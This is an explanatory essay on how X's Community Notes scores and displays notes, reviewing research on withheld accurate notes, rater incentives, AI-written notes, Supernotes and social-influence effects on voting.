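Under the basic rule, X shows a note if its intercept is above 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. Twitter already used the 0.40 threshold in 2022, and Truong and colleagues give both limits for the code published in June 2025. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists the viewpoint limit among the current system's checks. Notes with an intercept below about −0.05 get the status "Not Helpful". Notes between the two intercept thresholds stay at "Needs More Ratings", and X shows neither group to the public.

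A simplified example without regularisation shows what the rule does. Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, every rater's leniency is zero, and the raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. The first camp gives Note A an average rating of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.1. Each camp gives Note B an average of 0.7.

If *i* is Note A's intercept and *f* is its viewpoint, the formula fits both camps when

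0.2 + *i* + *f* = 0.9 and 0.2 + *i* − *f* = 0.1.

Adding the equations gives *i* = 0.3, and subtracting them gives *f* = 0.4. For Note B, the same steps give *i* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the first camp | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from the second camp | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Raw average if 80 of 100 raters are in the first camp | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Note viewpoint | 0.4 | 0 |
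| Note intercept | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

Note A would score higher on raw averages because the first camp is four times as large. If another thousand people from that camp rated it 0.9, its raw average would rise to 0.89, but its intercept would stay at 0.3 because neither equation depends on the size of the camps.

### When only one side has rated

The penalties matter most when one camp has not rated a note yet. Suppose five people from the first camp each rate a note 1. The overall mean accounts for 0.2 of each rating, so the intercept and the viewpoint must add up to the other 0.8. Any split would fit the ratings equally well, but the penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a viewpoint of the same size. The total penalty is therefore smallest when the viewpoint is five times as big as the intercept, at about 0.66 and 0.13.

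The note fails both tests, and more support from the same camp would hardly change its intercept. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty so that viewpoints would explain as much of the ratings as possible before a note got any credit. They did this because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

If five people from the second camp now also rate the note 1, viewpoints can no longer explain its support, because they raise one camp's predicted ratings by as much as they lower the other's. The intercept rises to about 0.79, and the note passes.

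Newcomers are a weak point in this method. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that regularisation pulls a new rater's estimated viewpoint towards zero, so the model treats a partisan with a short record as neutral. Because a neutral viewpoint cannot explain the rater's approval, the model attributes that approval to the intercept. In the example, five ratings of 1 from people at exactly zero would raise the intercept to about 0.78 without any ratings from the second camp. Real newcomers are rarely at exactly zero, and X's minimum of ten ratings reduces the problem further.

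### Disagreements that don't fit on one line

In 2022, Twitter represented each person's viewpoint with a single number, partly because its dataset was small. Adding a second number reduced the error on ratings held back for testing only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073.

Andreou and Sirivianos have since fitted the basic model to a much larger dataset of 212.9 million ratings, with two viewpoints for each rater and note. They then tested versions with different numbers of viewpoints on a newer set of 55.7 million ratings. The typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoints, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. Adding a third reduced the error by less than 0.001.

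The first viewpoint again looked like left against right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine lay furthest from zero on it. This is reasonable given the topics, but they had no separate measure of trust to check it against. In another test, two viewpoints estimated from other topics predicted people's ratings of COVID and Ukraine notes better than one did.

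Suppose a note cites a health agency. In each political camp, the half that trusts health agencies rates the note 0.9, and the other half rates it 0.1. Both camps average 0.5, so with an overall mean of 0.2, the note gets an intercept of 0.3 and a viewpoint score of zero. It would get the same scores if everyone had rated it 0.5.

Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those closest to zero on the second viewpoint and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding the second viewpoint to the model would not by itself change this, because the notes furthest from zero had low intercepts in both versions. Some of those notes may also have been less helpful. X would have to decide whether a note should bridge disagreement about institutions.

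### Extra models and a waiting period

X now runs several versions of the formula, which it describes in its public code repository (X, 2025). The Core model uses ratings from countries where Community Notes is well established, the Expansion model covers places where it launched recently, and Topic models use only notes on particular subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos also list minimum numbers of net helpful ratings, another method of combining ratings, and models for separate groups of contributors. Every version gives each person one viewpoint. X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025, after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

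A note that passes must still wait at least 30 minutes while more ratings arrive. During this time, a separate statistical model estimates whether the note will lose its "Helpful" status. The model's inputs include the reasons raters gave, whether ratings came in a burst, and how people rated other notes on the same post. If the note seems likely to lose its status, X can extend the wait to 180 minutes, but the formula still determines the final status.

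X also looks for people who coordinate to get notes shown. In May 2025 it began checking for unusual patterns between note writers and raters, as BetaNews reported in *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025).

### Accuracy depends on the raters

None of these steps compares a note with the facts. Accuracy affects the result only if raters reward it.

The mistake in the nosebleed example has nothing to do with politics. Suppose 30% of each camp rate the accurate note helpful and the rest rate it not helpful. Its viewpoint is zero and, with an overall mean of 0.2, its intercept is 0.1, so X does not show it. Now suppose someone else posts the correct advice, and a contributor adds a note telling readers to tilt their heads back. If 70% of each camp rate that note helpful, it gets the same scores as Note B, and X shows it.

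A rule that X added in February 2025 could leave the accurate note even worse off. The rule gives a note "Not Helpful" status if at least three people on each side have rated it, its helpfulness ratio is 0.4 or less on both sides, and the average of the two ratios is 0.3 or less. The nosebleed note meets all three conditions. X introduced the rule to remove poor proposals, and it probably does, but it cannot distinguish a poor note from an accurate one that most people on both sides reject.

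Bridging can still help accuracy when mistakes follow party lines, because a note needs approval from more than one camp. Wojcik and colleagues tested the bridging formula in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, some of whom saw a misleading post with a note and others the post alone. Notes chosen by the formula made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by an earlier rule that required 84% of ratings to be helpful. Republicans also rated the formula's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the others, and Democrats about three.

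The 41% is probably too high, because Twitter used the same survey to choose between algorithms, and the winner's result in such a comparison tends to be partly luck. In a later survey with new notes, the reduction was about 26%. Both figures also measure persuasion, because a note counts as "objectively informative" if it makes readers less likely to agree with a potentially misleading post. A convincing false note about a true post could have the same effect.

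### Scoring the raters

With the model's other terms fixed, a note's intercept is close to the plain average of its ratings after those terms are subtracted from each one. Goyal and colleagues show that every rater counts equally in this average, so someone who clicks at random has as much influence as someone who reads the sources, unless X removes the random rater first.

X does this by fitting the Core model twice. The first round gives notes provisional statuses. X then calculates how often each rater agreed with the outcomes and repeats the fit without those who agreed too rarely. According to X's *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of its guide, the score is

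(*s* − 10*h*) / *t*,

where *t* is the number of eligible ratings and *s* is the number that matched a note's final status. The penalty *h* counts the notes the person rated helpful that other raters had overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. Anyone who scores below 0.66 is left out of the second round.

A contributor with 15 matches in 20 eligible ratings scores 0.75 and stays in the rater pool. If she also rated one abusive note helpful, her score falls to 0.25. A contributor who matches 80% of the time would need about 72 eligible ratings to make up for one penalty of this kind.

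A rating counts toward a contributor's score only if it was made within 48 hours of the note's creation and, in most cases, before the note received a status. Contributors therefore can't raise their scores by going back to old notes and rating them to match the result. Notes that remain at "Needs More Ratings" don't count.

People who write notes must pass two more tests before their ratings count in the second round. They need at least five "Helpful" notes for every "Not Helpful" one, and their notes must have an average score of at least 0.05. In the 2022 data, all the filters together removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

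X's Topic models skip the rater filter because it would leave them with too little data. The Core model uses the filter, but in Truong and colleagues' simulations, the filter caught most raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes only while there were few of them. When these raters reached about 12% of all raters, they changed the consensus itself, and the filter no longer flagged them as outliers.

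Permission to write notes depends on Rating Impact, a separate points score that Twitter introduced in 2022. It also rises and falls with how well a contributor's ratings match the notes' final status. Writers can lose permission if at least three of their last five notes end up "Not Helpful".

### Why predicting the crowd pays

Both scores reward people for predicting what others will decide. Suppose a nurse correctly rates the accuracy of 20 first-aid notes, but the crowd reaches the wrong verdict on eight. She matches the crowd on 12, which gives her a score of 0.60, and X drops her ratings. X would keep the ratings of a contributor who knew nothing about first aid but could guess the popular answer.

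Her scores would not fall if she supported a note like Note A, which divided the camps and never received a final status. They fall only when the crowd confidently rejects an accurate note or approves a false one, which is when her dissent would be most useful.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe the temptation with a simple model. A contributor's rating is a weighted average of her own opinion and the verdict she expects:

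rating = *ρ* × own opinion + (1 − *ρ*) × expected verdict.

If she privately rates a note 0.9, expects a verdict of 0.1 and gives the two equal weight (*ρ* = 0.5), she reports 0.5, or "somewhat helpful". The researchers assume that *ρ* is lower for controversial notes, where people have more reason to worry that their rating will contradict the verdict.

They then looked for signs of this behaviour by comparing the periods before and after 1 October 2022, shortly after Rating Impact began. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the centre. Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes. The share of their ratings that went to these notes was 7.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if they had followed the same trend as other contributors.

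Among 1,202 contributors active both before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and how well a note matched the rater's viewpoint dropped from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic rating, but it could also mean contributors had begun to judge notes more on their merits, as Twitter wanted.

The effect of Rating Impact is hard to separate from that of other changes at the time. Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same date, and Elon Musk bought the company that October. The results are consistent with contributors beginning to conform, and the incentive to do so is real, but the results don't show how much Rating Impact contributed.

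X defends the scores as a way to keep out careless and hostile raters. Someone who clicks at random will rarely match two-thirds of the outcomes, and an organised group must first build up a record of ordinary ratings that agree with the outcomes. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quoted the programme's announcement that making newcomers earn permission to write had "increased average note quality so much" that it was extending the rule to everyone. The quoted passage gave no figures. If Twitter measured quality by contributors' ratings, writers learning to please the crowd would also have raised the average.

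As an alternative to filtering by agreement, Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent, even if they regularly disagree with the majority.

### Tags, sources and sampled raters

Community Notes does collect some judgments about accuracy. When contributors rate a note, they can select reasons for their rating, including that the note is incorrect or that its sources are missing or unreliable. X calls these reasons tags and uses some of them separately from the main rating.

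In one check, X looks for "incorrect" tags from raters who, according to its model, are unlikely to use them. If a note favours the left, for example, a left-leaning rater's complaint is more informative than a right-leaning rater's, because the left-leaning rater has less political reason to object. If a note gets more of these tags than the model predicts, it needs a higher score to be shown, and X may block it. X calls such tags "surprisingly popular", but it compares them with its model's predictions and doesn't ask raters to predict one another's answers.

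This should stop some inaccurate notes that both camps would otherwise like. But tags can only raise the threshold for display, so they can't help an accurate note get shown. They could even make the nosebleed note less likely to appear, since people in both camps would sincerely mark its correct advice as incorrect.

X's published code has a related check for "low diligence," which uses complaints about sources and can also keep a note hidden. Raters seem to care about sources. Solovev and Pröllochs, in research reviewed by Andreou and Sirivianos, found that the odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times higher when a note linked to an outside source, and that raters gave lower ratings to notes that relied on strongly biased sources. Raters can use a link to check the claim, but they can also rate a note helpful for having a link without opening it.

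The choice of raters also affects the decision. People who volunteer to rate a note may have seen it because they follow the post's author, or may feel strongly about the subject. X labels some ratings in its public data "population sampled" to distinguish them from ratings that contributors chose to give. Ratings from a random sample are harder for an organised group to dominate and better reflect what contributors in general think. But if most contributors believe in tilting the head back for a nosebleed, most of a random sample will too.

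## How often Community Notes withholds accurate notes

X can err by showing the public a wrong note or by withholding an accurate one, as it would if most people in both camps rejected the note about leaning forward. Researchers can estimate how often X shows wrong notes by checking a sample of the notes on display. Estimating how often it withholds accurate ones is harder, because someone has to check notes the public never saw and decide which deserved to appear.

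### Are the displayed notes accurate?

The best evidence concerns COVID-19 vaccines. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) describes a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes accurate. About six notes were not judged accurate, so the true share of COVID-19 vaccine notes with errors is probably between 1% and 6%.

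That is a good result, but it covers only one subject, and contributors can find plenty of official data on it. It also doesn't show how much the rating system contributed. X would have done nearly as well by displaying notes at random if 95% of all proposed vaccine notes were accurate, whereas the ratings would have made a large difference if only half were. The same experts would have to check a sample of the notes X withheld to find out how much the ratings helped.

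De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld work at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. In *The trust-consensus paradox* (2025), they reviewed the 50 notes with the most helpful ratings. More than three-quarters addressed the post's claim and were easy to understand, and 64% cited a broad range of reliable sources. The reviewers applied X's own criteria for a helpful note, so their findings are weaker evidence about accuracy than the vaccine study's.

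### About one note in ten

In data up to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% of notes had the status "Helpful", which means they are shown to the public. Another 87.1% were at "Needs More Ratings", and 3.5% were "Not Helpful". The helpful share has broadly declined since May 2024. Truong and colleagues cite research that found it was 13.1% in March 2024 and 8.2% in May 2025. On Meta's platforms, the helpful share was about 6%.

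These percentages are not error rates. Some notes are bad, and others are redundant because several people often write notes on the same post, which needs only one. Some contributors also write notes to argue that a post needs no correction, and X never displays those. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that contributors disagreed about whether the post was misleading on 69% of posts.

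Counting posts instead of notes avoids counting a post more than once when it has several notes. Between January 2021 and January 2025, 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note had a note rated helpful, according to research cited by Truong and colleagues. This figure still doesn't show how many of the other posts had an accurate proposed note.

### Where the 74% figure comes from

One widely quoted estimate of how often Community Notes withholds accurate notes comes from *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that wants platforms to do more about disinformation. The Center started with over a million notes and kept those written between 1 January and 25 August 2024 that contained words about elections and voting. It then kept only posts whose notes had more than 150 ratings in total, which left 3,192 posts. From these, its researchers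 picked out 283 English-language posts with misleading claims about the US elections or candidates.

The researchers called a note accurate if it explained why the post was wrong, cited a reputable source and agreed with an independent fact-check. They found that 209 of the 283 posts (74%) had at least one accurate note but displayed none. Those posts had 2.2 billion views.

Only 20 of the 283 posts displayed a note, while another 209 had an accurate note that was not displayed. Of these 229 posts, 91% displayed no note, so the Center's headline figure arguably understates the problem in its sample.

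But that sample consists of heavily rated posts on perhaps the most divisive subject in American politics, in an election year. Truong and colleagues quote the 74% as though it applied to misleading posts on X in general, which the sample can't support. The Center's staff also decided which notes were accurate, although requiring agreement with an outside fact-check limits how much their opinions could affect the result.

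In a smaller review with similar results, De la Fuente and colleagues examined the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US elections that had the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two.

### Too few ratings or too much disagreement?

Some notes with the status "Needs More Ratings" have too few ratings, but others have many ratings but too little agreement among raters with different viewpoints. The Center's posts had more than 150 ratings each, and all but one of the 209 undisplayed notes were marked "Needs More Ratings".

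The R Street Institute examined notes written by AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. Its figures imply that about 22,500 of these notes had the status "Needs More Ratings". Of those, 7,040 (31%) had too few ratings, and the other 69% carried a flag in X's data that R Street interprets as a sign of one-sided support.

However, a note can have one-sided support just because nobody from the other camp has rated it yet. The 69% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of these notes held back by disagreement. The figure may also be different for notes written by people.

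Some false posts show no note because nobody has written one. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Five displayed a note. About half of the rest had a proposed note that hadn't received enough helpful ratings, and the others had none. They also looked at 50 posts with false claims about who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Just over 20% displayed a note, and fewer than 15% of the rest had a proposed one, so a looser display rule would still have left most of those posts without a note.

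### The Los Angeles mayoral primary

In the days after Los Angeles held its mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes, none of them for Spencer Pratt, the leading conservative challenger. One post that called this impossible got 4.6 million views.

The claim was false and easy to check. On the night of 3 June, the Associated Press's automated results feed added votes for one group of candidates, including Mayor Karen Bass and Nithya Raman. Sixty seconds later it added votes for the group that included Pratt. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates, which together gave Pratt 21,870 votes, Bass 12,850 and Raman 9,521. The county's records were public. Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles under President Trump, reviewed them and said they showed that every candidate had received votes in every update.

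In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found that contributors had proposed 60 notes on 29 posts by 10 June, and that X had displayed none of them. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page, and eight argued that the claim was true.

NoteTracker, a dashboard that distinguishes notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones, classified nearly all of these notes as "No Consensus", so a lack of ratings doesn't explain why they were withheld. DiResta concludes that when one political faction is motivated to believe a claim, its members can in effect veto a basic fact-check. This is the most natural reading, since the evidence was clear and plenty of people were willing to write notes. But she doesn't break the ratings down by viewpoint, so many of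 the people who believed the rumour may never have rated the notes.

The same rule also kept the false notes off the site. One came from X's Collaborative Notes, in which an AI model drafts a note after someone flags a post and contributors then rate the draft (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). On a post with 2.9 million views, the AI confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed, but missed that the claim was wrong. It later corrected the note. If X had shown the first draft, the rumour would have seemed officially confirmed.

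### A simulation with known answers

In real data, nobody knows how many of the withheld notes deserved to appear, so Truong and colleagues simulated the notes and the raters. They gave each of 20,000 notes a "true helpfulness" and a viewpoint, and each of 10,750 raters a leniency and a viewpoint. They put these values into the formula X uses to predict ratings and drew about 1.84 million ratings at random from the resulting probabilities. As on the real site, some notes and raters had far more ratings than others.

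They then ran X's published code on the ratings and compared its decisions with those it would have made given the true values. They also ran a simpler test in which 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes.

| Error | Everyone rates everything | Realistic pattern of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful notes that the code withheld | 1.3% | Over 40% |
| Unhelpful notes that the code showed | 2.7% | Rarely above 20% |
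| Shown notes that were unhelpful | 7.0% | Almost 80% in the worst case |
| Withheld notes that were helpful | 0.5% | Rarely above 20% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Truong and colleagues put the rates in the first and third rows at 30% to 40% for their mildest realistic case.)

Every rater in these tests was honest, so good notes can stay hidden without anyone trying to suppress them. The main difference between the two columns is probably the amount of data. Each note had 2,000 ratings in the simpler test, but an average of 92 in the realistic one, where many notes had far fewer. With so few ratings, chance can make a good note look partisan. If five raters are drawn at random from two camps of equal size, all five will come from the same camp one time in 16. True helpfulness also varied more in the realistic test, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of having fewer ratings.

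The code also withheld more good notes when people mostly rated notes from their own side, and fewer when they mostly rated notes from the other side. When raters differed greatly in leniency, it withheld more than 80% of the good notes.

The second and third rows are consistent because they use different denominators. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes are helpful, and the code shows 120 of those and 80 of the 800 unhelpful ones. It has shown 10% of the unhelpful notes, but they make up 40% of the 200 notes the public sees. Many such mistakes are small. In the mildest case, the shown notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

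None of these figures measures accuracy. In the model, simulated people of any viewpoint are more likely to rate a note helpful if its "true helpfulness" is higher. The correct nosebleed note, which 70% of each camp rejects, would have low true helpfulness, so withholding it would count as a success in the simulation.

Truong and colleagues also added raters who deliberately marked down good notes from one side. When they made up about 20% of all raters, the code withheld every good note they targeted and treated the other side's notes much as before. In some polarized settings, 5% was enough to hide nine in ten of the targeted notes.

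De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer on X with more than 100,000 followers who called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured weather event" and asked those followers to vote against the note on the post. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note disappeared. The researchers found no strong evidence that foreign governments had successfully manipulated the ratings.

### Notes that disappear or arrive late

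X keeps recalculating a note's score after it appears, so a displayed note can later disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 displayed notes from late 2022 to July 2024 and found that 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status. The odds of losing it were about 17% higher for notes on health posts, 18% higher for political posts, and 31% lower for science posts. Notes on posts by verified users and by people with many followers also disappeared more often.

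Displaying a note attracts new raters. Chuai and colleagues examined the four hours after display and found that the number of ratings immediately jumped by 17% for notes that lasted and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were positive, but people who had usually disagreed with the note's writer became more negative, while people who had usually agreed became more positive. Those who had usually disagreed gave only 7.9% of the ratings around the time of display, but their opposition matters a great deal under a bridging rule.

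The researchers then reran X's code without the ratings that these opponents gave after the notes were displayed. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarized voting, more than poor quality, explains why notes vanish. The role of polarized voting is well supported. It is less certain that it matters more than poor quality, because removing critics will raise the score of a bad note as well as a good one, and nobody checked whether the vanished notes were accurate. But the opponents also marked down notes with high-quality sources, which suggests that they weren't just catching errors.

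A few very active raters also have a large influence. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings and found that 20% of raters had given about 80% of them. The most active raters were also the most politically one-sided. When the researchers reran the code without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) were no longer displayed.

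Removing only ten of 1.3 million people still removes a great many ratings, and notes close to the threshold could change status for that reason alone. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much the result depends on who these people are. Nudo and colleagues also didn't check whether the notes that dropped out were right or wrong.

Even a note that stays up may appear too late for most readers to see it. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its displayed note. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, the 20 posts with a displayed note had 50 million views, but the notes had just under 4 million, so most people who saw the posts did not see the corrections.

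### Notes written by AI

Raters agree that a note is helpful more often when an AI wrote it than when a person did. In R Street's data, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes with a status of either "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", 88.8% of AI notes were rated "Helpful", compared with 68.5% of human notes. X also displayed a larger share of AI notes among political notes, 15.8% compared with 5.7% of human ones.

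Only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes reached a verdict, so the verdict figures that R Street treats as a measure of quality leave out most notes. The notes left out include those on which opposing camps of raters disagreed.

R Street's most optimistic estimate is that about 6,190 more AI notes would appear if people rated the 7,040 that lack ratings. That assumes these notes would succeed as often as those that had already reached a verdict. But more ratings would also reveal that some of them divide the camps. Counting the one-sided notes, only about 26% of the AI notes with enough ratings to judge reached helpful status. At that rate, the extra ratings would add about 1,800 notes.

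The comparison with people is also not exact, because AI accounts can only write notes that call a post misleading, whereas 17.6% of human notes said the post was not misleading. This difference can't explain the whole gap. Even if every helpful human note came from the remaining 82.4%, the success rate of those notes would be 10.8%, well below the AI accounts' 18.0%.

Raters' feedback suggests some reasons why AI notes do well. Raters were less likely to criticize AI notes as biased or speculative, and slightly more likely to praise their sources. Every AI note included a link, compared with 87.8% of human notes. These qualities are reasonable to reward and probably go with accuracy, but R Street didn't check whether the notes were true. When raters rejected AI notes, their most common complaint was that the post didn't need one, often because the AI had corrected a joke.

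Supernotes, a method developed by researchers including a member of X's Community Notes team, makes agreement the explicit target. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, describe how it works:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the existing notes on a post and writes 100 candidate notes that combine them.
2. A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicts how each member of a randomly chosen jury of contributors would rate each candidate.
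3. X's formula turns the predicted ratings into a score.
4. The system discards candidates that are biased, speculative or too long, or that contain new or broken links, and keeps the one with the highest score.

De and colleagues asked 42 people, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. The participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. When the researchers entered the participants' ratings into X's formula, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24. Both averages are below the 0.40 that X requires to show a note, so many of the preferred notes might still have stayed hidden. The test also used only posts where the system had predicted that its own note would win.

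The simulated jury did improve the choice of note. In a follow-up, 20 people preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time. But the jury selects the candidate with the highest predicted approval, so it can favour a mistake that raters on both sides share. The system is also barred from adding new links, which prevents it from inventing sources but also from finding a better one than the contributors did.

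Agreement among raters is some evidence that a note is accurate, because raters across the political spectrum tend to like clear writing and good sources. This evidence weakens once writers learn to produce those features whether or not the note is accurate. A false note with a neutral tone and two links may win agreement more easily than a blunt, correct one. The vaccine study can't show how often this happens, because it came out before X began accepting automated notes.

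### The case for withholding notes

Withholding a note can be the right decision even when it is probably accurate. A displayed note carries the authority of a verdict from the whole community, and a wrong one may discredit the right ones. If a correct note does an amount of good *B* and a wrong one does an amount of harm *H*, showing a note is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds

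*H* / (*B* + *H*).

If a wrong note does as much harm as a correct one does good, any note that is more likely right than wrong should appear. If a wrong note does nine times as much harm, only notes with at least a 90% chance of being correct should appear. In Los Angeles, 51 of the 59 notes that took a side (86%) were correct, so a note picked at random from them would meet the first threshold but not the second.

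Notes do substantial good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites research that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared. Withholding accurate notes does the most harm on posts about health or elections that get millions of views, and agreement is hard to reach on those subjects.

Supporters of the current rule also argue that it helps maintain trust. De la Fuente and colleagues find that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes, including some whose own posts have received notes. They suspect that this trust depends partly on X showing notes sparingly, and that it would fall if X put more notes on controversial posts.

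People might trust Community Notes less if X displayed more of the accurate notes it now withholds, but none of the cited studies tested this. The research compared Community Notes with plain misinformation flags and found that people trusted the notes more, mainly because the notes explained the context. Professional fact-checkers could also write such explanations.

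## Choosing what voters are asked and shown

A site's designers decide what to ask voters, how much of other people's votes to show them, which text to put first and how much checking to expect, and each decision changes what the vote count measures.

### Separate votes for quality and agreement

In 2022 LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in reasoning and AI, tried to separate the quality of a comment from agreement with it by letting readers vote on each comment in two ways. With the first vote, readers say whether they want to see more comments like this one. This vote affects the comment's position on the page and its author's karma, a running score of the votes each member has received. With the second, readers say whether they agree with the comment. The site displays the agreement score but doesn't use it to sort comments or calculate karma. Readers can also cast a strong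 vote of either kind, which counts for more if they have more karma.

The administrators tried the system on more than 15 threads before extending it to all new ones. They reported that it worked as they had hoped, with readers rewarding good comments they disagreed with. The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, adopted the system two months later. Its staff had planned a longer trial but went ahead early because few authors were opting in. Neither site randomly assigned threads to one vote or two, so their reports can't show how much the second vote changed the first.

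Some users were relieved to be able to judge quality and agreement separately. Others found the page cluttered and resented having to judge every comment twice. Many comments contain several claims, and a single agreement vote can't show which one a reader rejects. One user said that seeing a good quality score beside a poor agreement score made him want to stop posting. Another thought agreement should affect the ranking, since people want to recommend what they believe is true. This objection is reasonable for a page that answers a factual question, where visitors want to see the right answer first.

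If quality and agreement votes nearly always match, asking for both may add little. On the Effective Altruism Forum, comments with high quality scores also tended to have high agreement scores. Readers may have upvoted comments because they agreed with them, or true comments may have earned both kinds of vote. The number of voters could also explain much of the pattern. If 60% of voters approve of a comment and 60% agree with it, it scores +4 on both with 20 voters and +40 on both with 200. Percentages are therefore a better test of overlap than totals.

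Even when voters use both votes as intended, the separation has limited power to help a correct minority answer. Suppose 30% of voters believe the correct nosebleed advice and 70% believe the wrong advice. Of those who agree with an answer, 90% approve of its quality. Of those who disagree, a share *s* approve anyway. The wrong answer's lead in approval is then

(0.7 − 0.3) × (0.9 − *s*).

If *s* is 0.1, the lead is 32 percentage points. If the second vote encourages readers to be fairer and *s* rises to 0.5, the lead shrinks to 16 points. The lead reaches zero only when readers approve of answers they reject as often as answers they accept. The correct answer would move ahead only if readers noticed something better about it, such as its explanation or source.

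Asking voters directly about accuracy seems the obvious alternative, and the crowds that judged news well were answering questions of that kind. But neither those experiments nor the studies of AI answers described earlier randomly assigned some people to rate accuracy and others to rate helpfulness. A developer could test this by showing everyone the same answers, some known to be wrong, and randomly varying only the question. Asking "Is this correct?" helps only if it produces a larger vote gap between correct and incorrect answers than "Is this helpful?" does.

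### Planted first votes

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on showing earlier votes. On a social news site, the researchers gave randomly chosen comments one artificial upvote or downvote as soon as they were posted, and left other comments alone. The upvote made a positive rating 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average.

The average score on the site was only 1.9, so a 25% increase was about half a point. The effect was more noticeable among the most popular comments. Comments with an artificial upvote were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10 or more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, and the bias lasted throughout the five-month experiment.

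Artificial downvotes led some people to add their own, but more people responded with upvotes, and the final scores were about the same as for untouched comments.

An upvote might raise a score by attracting people who like most things, without changing anyone's mind. Taylor (2013) reports little evidence of this in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. The artificial votes attracted more voters, but they also changed the proportion of upvotes within groups of similar users, so changed opinions explain at least part of the result.

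Experiments on Reddit suggest that sites can't rely on readers to correct an unfair downvote. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), a single random upvote raised a post's average score and a single random downvote lowered it, although the downvote did not make a very high score less likely. One possible reason readers don't fully correct a downvote is that Reddit uses scores to order what people see, so a downvote can move a post down the page, where fewer people see it and have the chance to correct the vote. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), which describes larger experiments on 93,019 posts and 128,316 comments, contrasts this ordering with the time-based order in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment.

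This is bad for correct answers that only a minority of readers believe. If 70% of readers believe in tilting the head back and vote accordingly, the first vote on each answer will favour the misconception 70% of the time. Later voters may then give the wrong answer a larger lead than they would have if they had voted only on their own beliefs.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate the same quantities five times in a row. Some saw other people's estimates between rounds, and a control group did not. Among those who saw them, estimates moved closer together, but the collective error did not shrink. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and people became more confident.

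Suppose the true value is 100 and five people guess 60, 75, 80, 90 and 110. Their average is 83. If everyone then moves halfway towards that average, the guesses become 71.5, 79, 81.5, 86.5 and 96.5. The average is still 83, but the true value now lies outside the range of guesses. An outsider would see a group in close agreement and have less reason to suspect that it was wrong.

Social influence can also make groups more accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and 54 estimation tasks. Groups were more likely to improve after communicating when their first guesses included a few that were far too high. Suppose the truth is 100 and the guesses are 90, 100, 100, 110 and 1,000, averaging 280. If someone who guessed 100 persuades everyone to move a third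 of the way towards that guess, the average falls to 220.

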